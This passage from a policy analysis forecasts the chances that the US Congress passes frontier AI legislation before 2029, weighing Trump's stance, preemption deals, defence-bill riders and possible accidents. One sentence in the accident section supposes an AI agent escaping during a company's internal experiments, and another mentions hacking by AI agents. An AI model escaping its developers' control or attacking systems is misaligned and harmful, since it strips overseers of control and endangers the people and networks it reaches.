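By early November Trump sounded more open to rules. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 6 November, three days after the election, he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns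 against robust regulations*).

These remarks can be reconciled, because Trump seems willing to have guardrails that he controls or that companies accept voluntarily, but unwilling to let an outside body slow the industry down. His November remark to foreign leaders is weaker evidence about a domestic bill than it first seems, since any American president might resist foreign rules for American companies. Since the election, however, he has not promised to sign a frontier AI law.

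Trump's record on AI regulation is mixed. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote the bill, the First Lady campaigned for it, and the House passed it 409 to 2. This suggests he will sign an AI law that is popular, narrow and associated with his own side. But in May 2026 he postponed his own executive order on frontier models after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, and the final version was weaker. They could also lobby him against a bill during the ten days he has to sign or veto it.

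The China condition would rule out some bills more clearly than others. A developer can publish a safety plan without delaying a release, and a three-week test takes little time. But Trump would have an obvious reason to veto a bill that made every model wait for an official's permission, or one that imposed a pause like the one Bernie Sanders has proposed.

### The forecasts

Reuters wrote that any AI legislation "would face steep odds" under Trump, because he had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. In the same story, Ed Mills of the investment bank Raymond James said legislation was more likely "than people anticipate." He thought that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could try to insert AI rules into bills that Congress has to pass every year. He didn't put a number on the likelihood, so his claim is compatible with fairly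 low odds.

Shakeel Hashim made the boldest forecast. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the day after the election, he expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. It would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and would displace fewer state laws than that act would. Sacks predicted a similar law three days later, but Hashim did not share his political stake in alarming people.

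Hashim argued that large majorities leave Democrats with less need to compromise, and that a heavy defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump. The AI industry's campaign groups had also lost the race that mattered most to them, so members of Congress had less reason to fear them. On whether Trump would sign a bill, Hashim argued that he hates losing and might replace the advisers he blames for the result. Hashim also expected AI companies to soften their opposition because they have to prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029. He added that "with Trump, nothing is certain".

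The argument about campaign money is sound, but the first two are weaker. A larger House majority lets leaders ignore dissenting Democrats, but they still need at least four Republican senators, who can ask for changes. The election also removed many Republicans in competitive seats, who had the most reason to break with Trump. Most of the survivors come from safer seats, where the bigger danger is a primary challenger endorsed by the president. Some may well decide that Trump is now a liability, but that could take more than a few months to affect their votes.

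The timetable also looks too fast. After the 2008 financial crisis, Democrats had nearly 60 senators and a president who wanted new banking rules, and the Dodd-Frank Act still took 13 months from the administration's proposal to the president's signature. In September 2026, when many lawmakers were already becoming more open to AI rules, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) cautioned that action might not come quickly.

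Analysts who expect a law tend to expect a milder one. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londoño, 2026) argues that because a bill has to survive a veto, the result could be light-touch regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londoño works at the libertarian Cato Institute and would welcome that outcome, but his reasoning requires only that the veto threat be credible. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), written in early December, suggests that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

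Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will act against the industry at all. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in a post that Newsweek quotes. He thinks technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the campaigns of the people who vote on those laws. His account fits the history of social media legislation fairly well, but it's less convincing after an election in which AI money did so badly.

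Investors' expectations are unclear. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to Smith, but *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expected companies' spending on AI to stay strong in 2027. Companies would be less likely to spend that much if they expected a law to stop them from selling new models.

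### Attaching AI rules to a bill Trump needs

A president can veto a standalone AI bill without much harm to his other plans. He would find it harder to veto the annual defence bill, or the bills that fund the government, over a few pages on AI. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades.

This route has already produced one AI law over Trump's veto, though the dispute wasn't about AI. In December 2020 he vetoed the defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal the law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The bill contained the National AI Initiative Act, which required the Commerce Department to write the voluntary guide to AI risk that the Trump administration later wanted to edit. The 109 House Republicans who joined the override did so for the sake of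 soldiers' pay and weapons programmes.

The same route has also failed for AI. In November 2025 Republican leaders were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to put it in the defence bill, but left it out in December after members of both parties objected. A controversial addition can put the whole bill at risk, so the leaders negotiating it tend to drop anything that might lose them votes.

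Small, technical measures have the best chance of passing under these conditions. The defence bill could plausibly require the Pentagon's suppliers to report AI security incidents, or write the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law. A new department with power over every frontier model would be far too large to add to the bill unnoticed. Democrats could instead refuse to fund the government unless the department is created, but they would probably be blamed for the resulting shutdown.

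### Trading state laws for federal ones

Preemption is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer, because Trump has repeatedly asked Congress for it and many AI companies want it. Before the election, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to pass it through the normal process, according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* by LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI saw this as an opportunity to get a serious federal AI policy in exchange, but thought there would most likely be no deal, because the parties were too polarised and any deal had to satisfy the industry and many other groups at once.

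In January the parties will switch roles. Democrats will write the bill, and Republicans will have to decide what they want in return for four votes and Trump's signature. Democrats can also wait longer than the AI companies, because if the talks fail, the laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force, and states with new Democratic governors may add more.

Democrats also have a political reason to wait, since they might have a president of their own party in 2029 and could then pass a law without preemption. But two more years is a long time at the current pace of AI progress, and Democrats who believe the risks are as serious as they say will find the delay hard to defend.

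The trade could lose Democratic votes as it gains Republican ones. If 10 Democratic senators refused to give up state laws, the bill would need 14 Republicans to end debate. That might still be feasible, because Cruz and Thune would be urging their colleagues to support it.

How many Democrats drop their support will depend on the bill's details. When Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year preemption in June, a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call. Over seven weeks, they narrowed the preemption and turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Public Knowledge then supported the act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. This is only one group and one bill, but it suggests that critics on the left object more to how much state law a bill displaces than to preemption itself.

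### What an accident could change

Congress created America's drug approval system after a disaster. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and in June 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress changed the law so that the government had to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

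This history gives Sacks some support, because a milder check turned into the kind of licensing he fears, though it took 24 years and a second disaster. It also shows, as Ed Mills argues, that a serious accident could make possible a law that looks hopeless today.

However, a frightening incident isn't always enough to get a law passed. In September 2026, after the hacking by AI agents and public warnings from AI researchers, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, but it passed none, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The drug poisonings, by contrast, killed many identifiable people, and everyone could see which product was responsible. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital network, the AI company, the hospital and the software maker would blame one another.

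The kind of accident would also influence the kind of law. The case for testing models before release would be stronger if someone used a publicly available model to help build a weapon, as would the case for rules on internal use if an agent escaped during a company's own experiments. After a panic, though, Congress might pass a law that doesn't closely fit the accident.

### What the companies want

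Some Republicans who distrust regulation might accept it if the regulated companies asked for it. Newsweek reports that the industry is increasingly open to rules, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation". He has said he would be open to a pause in advanced AI development if it were verifiable and "truly global", including China, though he thinks this is unlikely.

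Companies' support for regulation in general matters less than their support for a specific bill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all favour a federal standard while disagreeing about liability, open models and who does the testing. Massie's complaint is also relevant, because a bill that every large developer likes may require little of them.

The White House Accord offers a possible compromise. Its signatories have already promised to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so a law making the audits compulsory would add little to their obligations if they intend to keep that promise. Trump would find it awkward to describe his own accord as robust regulation, and Democrats could add penalties and require the auditors to publish their findings. Sacks has warned about this move from voluntary to compulsory standards, but the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

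### Moves since the election

Neither chamber has passed a frontier AI bill in the post-election session, and the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar have shown no public sign of reviving. Most activity has been preparation for January.

On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were then competing to be majority leader. He called for a "day-one plan" with outside evaluation of models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and rules for holding AI companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked them to consider creating a special Senate committee on AI and banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. The next day, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly (*Senator proposes select committee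 on AI*, 2026).

Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He wanted to start by moving existing bipartisan bills through the Senate and to set up a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer won the contest on 1 December and does not have to follow either plan. But neither Hickenlooper nor Van Hollen made pre-release approval the centre of the party's agenda, though both had reason to appeal to the senators most worried about AI.

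Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, may matter more. In October she published her own principles for a law, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). As chair, she could write the first Senate draft, and Cruz could no longer keep a bill off the committee's agenda.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee like the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Congress can create such a committee without the president's signature. A new committee would give members time to learn the subject, but it could also slow a bill down, because the chairs of existing committees usually resist losing jurisdiction.

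In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are launching an AI safety caucus with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-wrote a kill switch bill. A caucus cannot pass legislation, but this one would be useful if it found more Republicans like Moran, since overriding a veto would take 30 of them.

### What could become law before 2029

A federal law on frontier models has a real chance, though it is less likely than not. A frontier bill has about a three-in-four chance of getting a House floor vote, which it would almost certainly win. If there is then a 55% chance that 60 senators let some version through, and a 60% chance that Trump signs it or lets it become law, the chance of all three is 0.75 × 0.55 × 0.6, or about 25%. Attaching a measure to the defence bill, or a rush to act after an accident, might raise the total to about 35%.

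The odds fall as the government's power over releases grows. In the table below, each row includes the laws in the rows beneath it:

| What the law contains | Rough chance of enactment by 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|
| At least published safety plans and incident reports | 35% |
| Compulsory outside audits or testing as well | 25% |
| A government power to stop a dangerous model as well | 15% |
| Approval before every frontier release | 2% |

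Reporting rules have the best chance of becoming law because California and other states already impose them on the same companies, so a federal version would add little cost and could come with preemption of state laws. Audits and testing have support from Hawley, Obernolte and the companies that signed the accord. It would be harder to get Trump to accept a power to stop a dangerous model, although Cruz and Thune discussed one and a narrow emergency version might still pass.

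There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that Democratic leaders would put an approval requirement in their main bill. They would then have to keep it there while bargaining for four Republican senators' votes. Hawley might be one of the four, since he and Richard Blumenthal called for licensing sophisticated general-purpose models in a framework they published in September 2023. But their later bill requires testing, not approval. Trump would also have to sign the requirement into law, a few years after issuing an order that expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The 2% estimate mostly reflects the possibility of a disaster large enough to change all these positions.

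Democrats, too, have a reason to hesitate, because Trump would choose the leaders of any approval agency that opened before 2029. Those officials would decide whether Anthropic, which the administration has already tried to cut off from government work, could sell its next model. A Democrat who wants such an agency might prefer to create it under the next president, or at least delay its powers until then. A law that relied instead on independent auditors and published test results would give Trump's appointees much less leverage.
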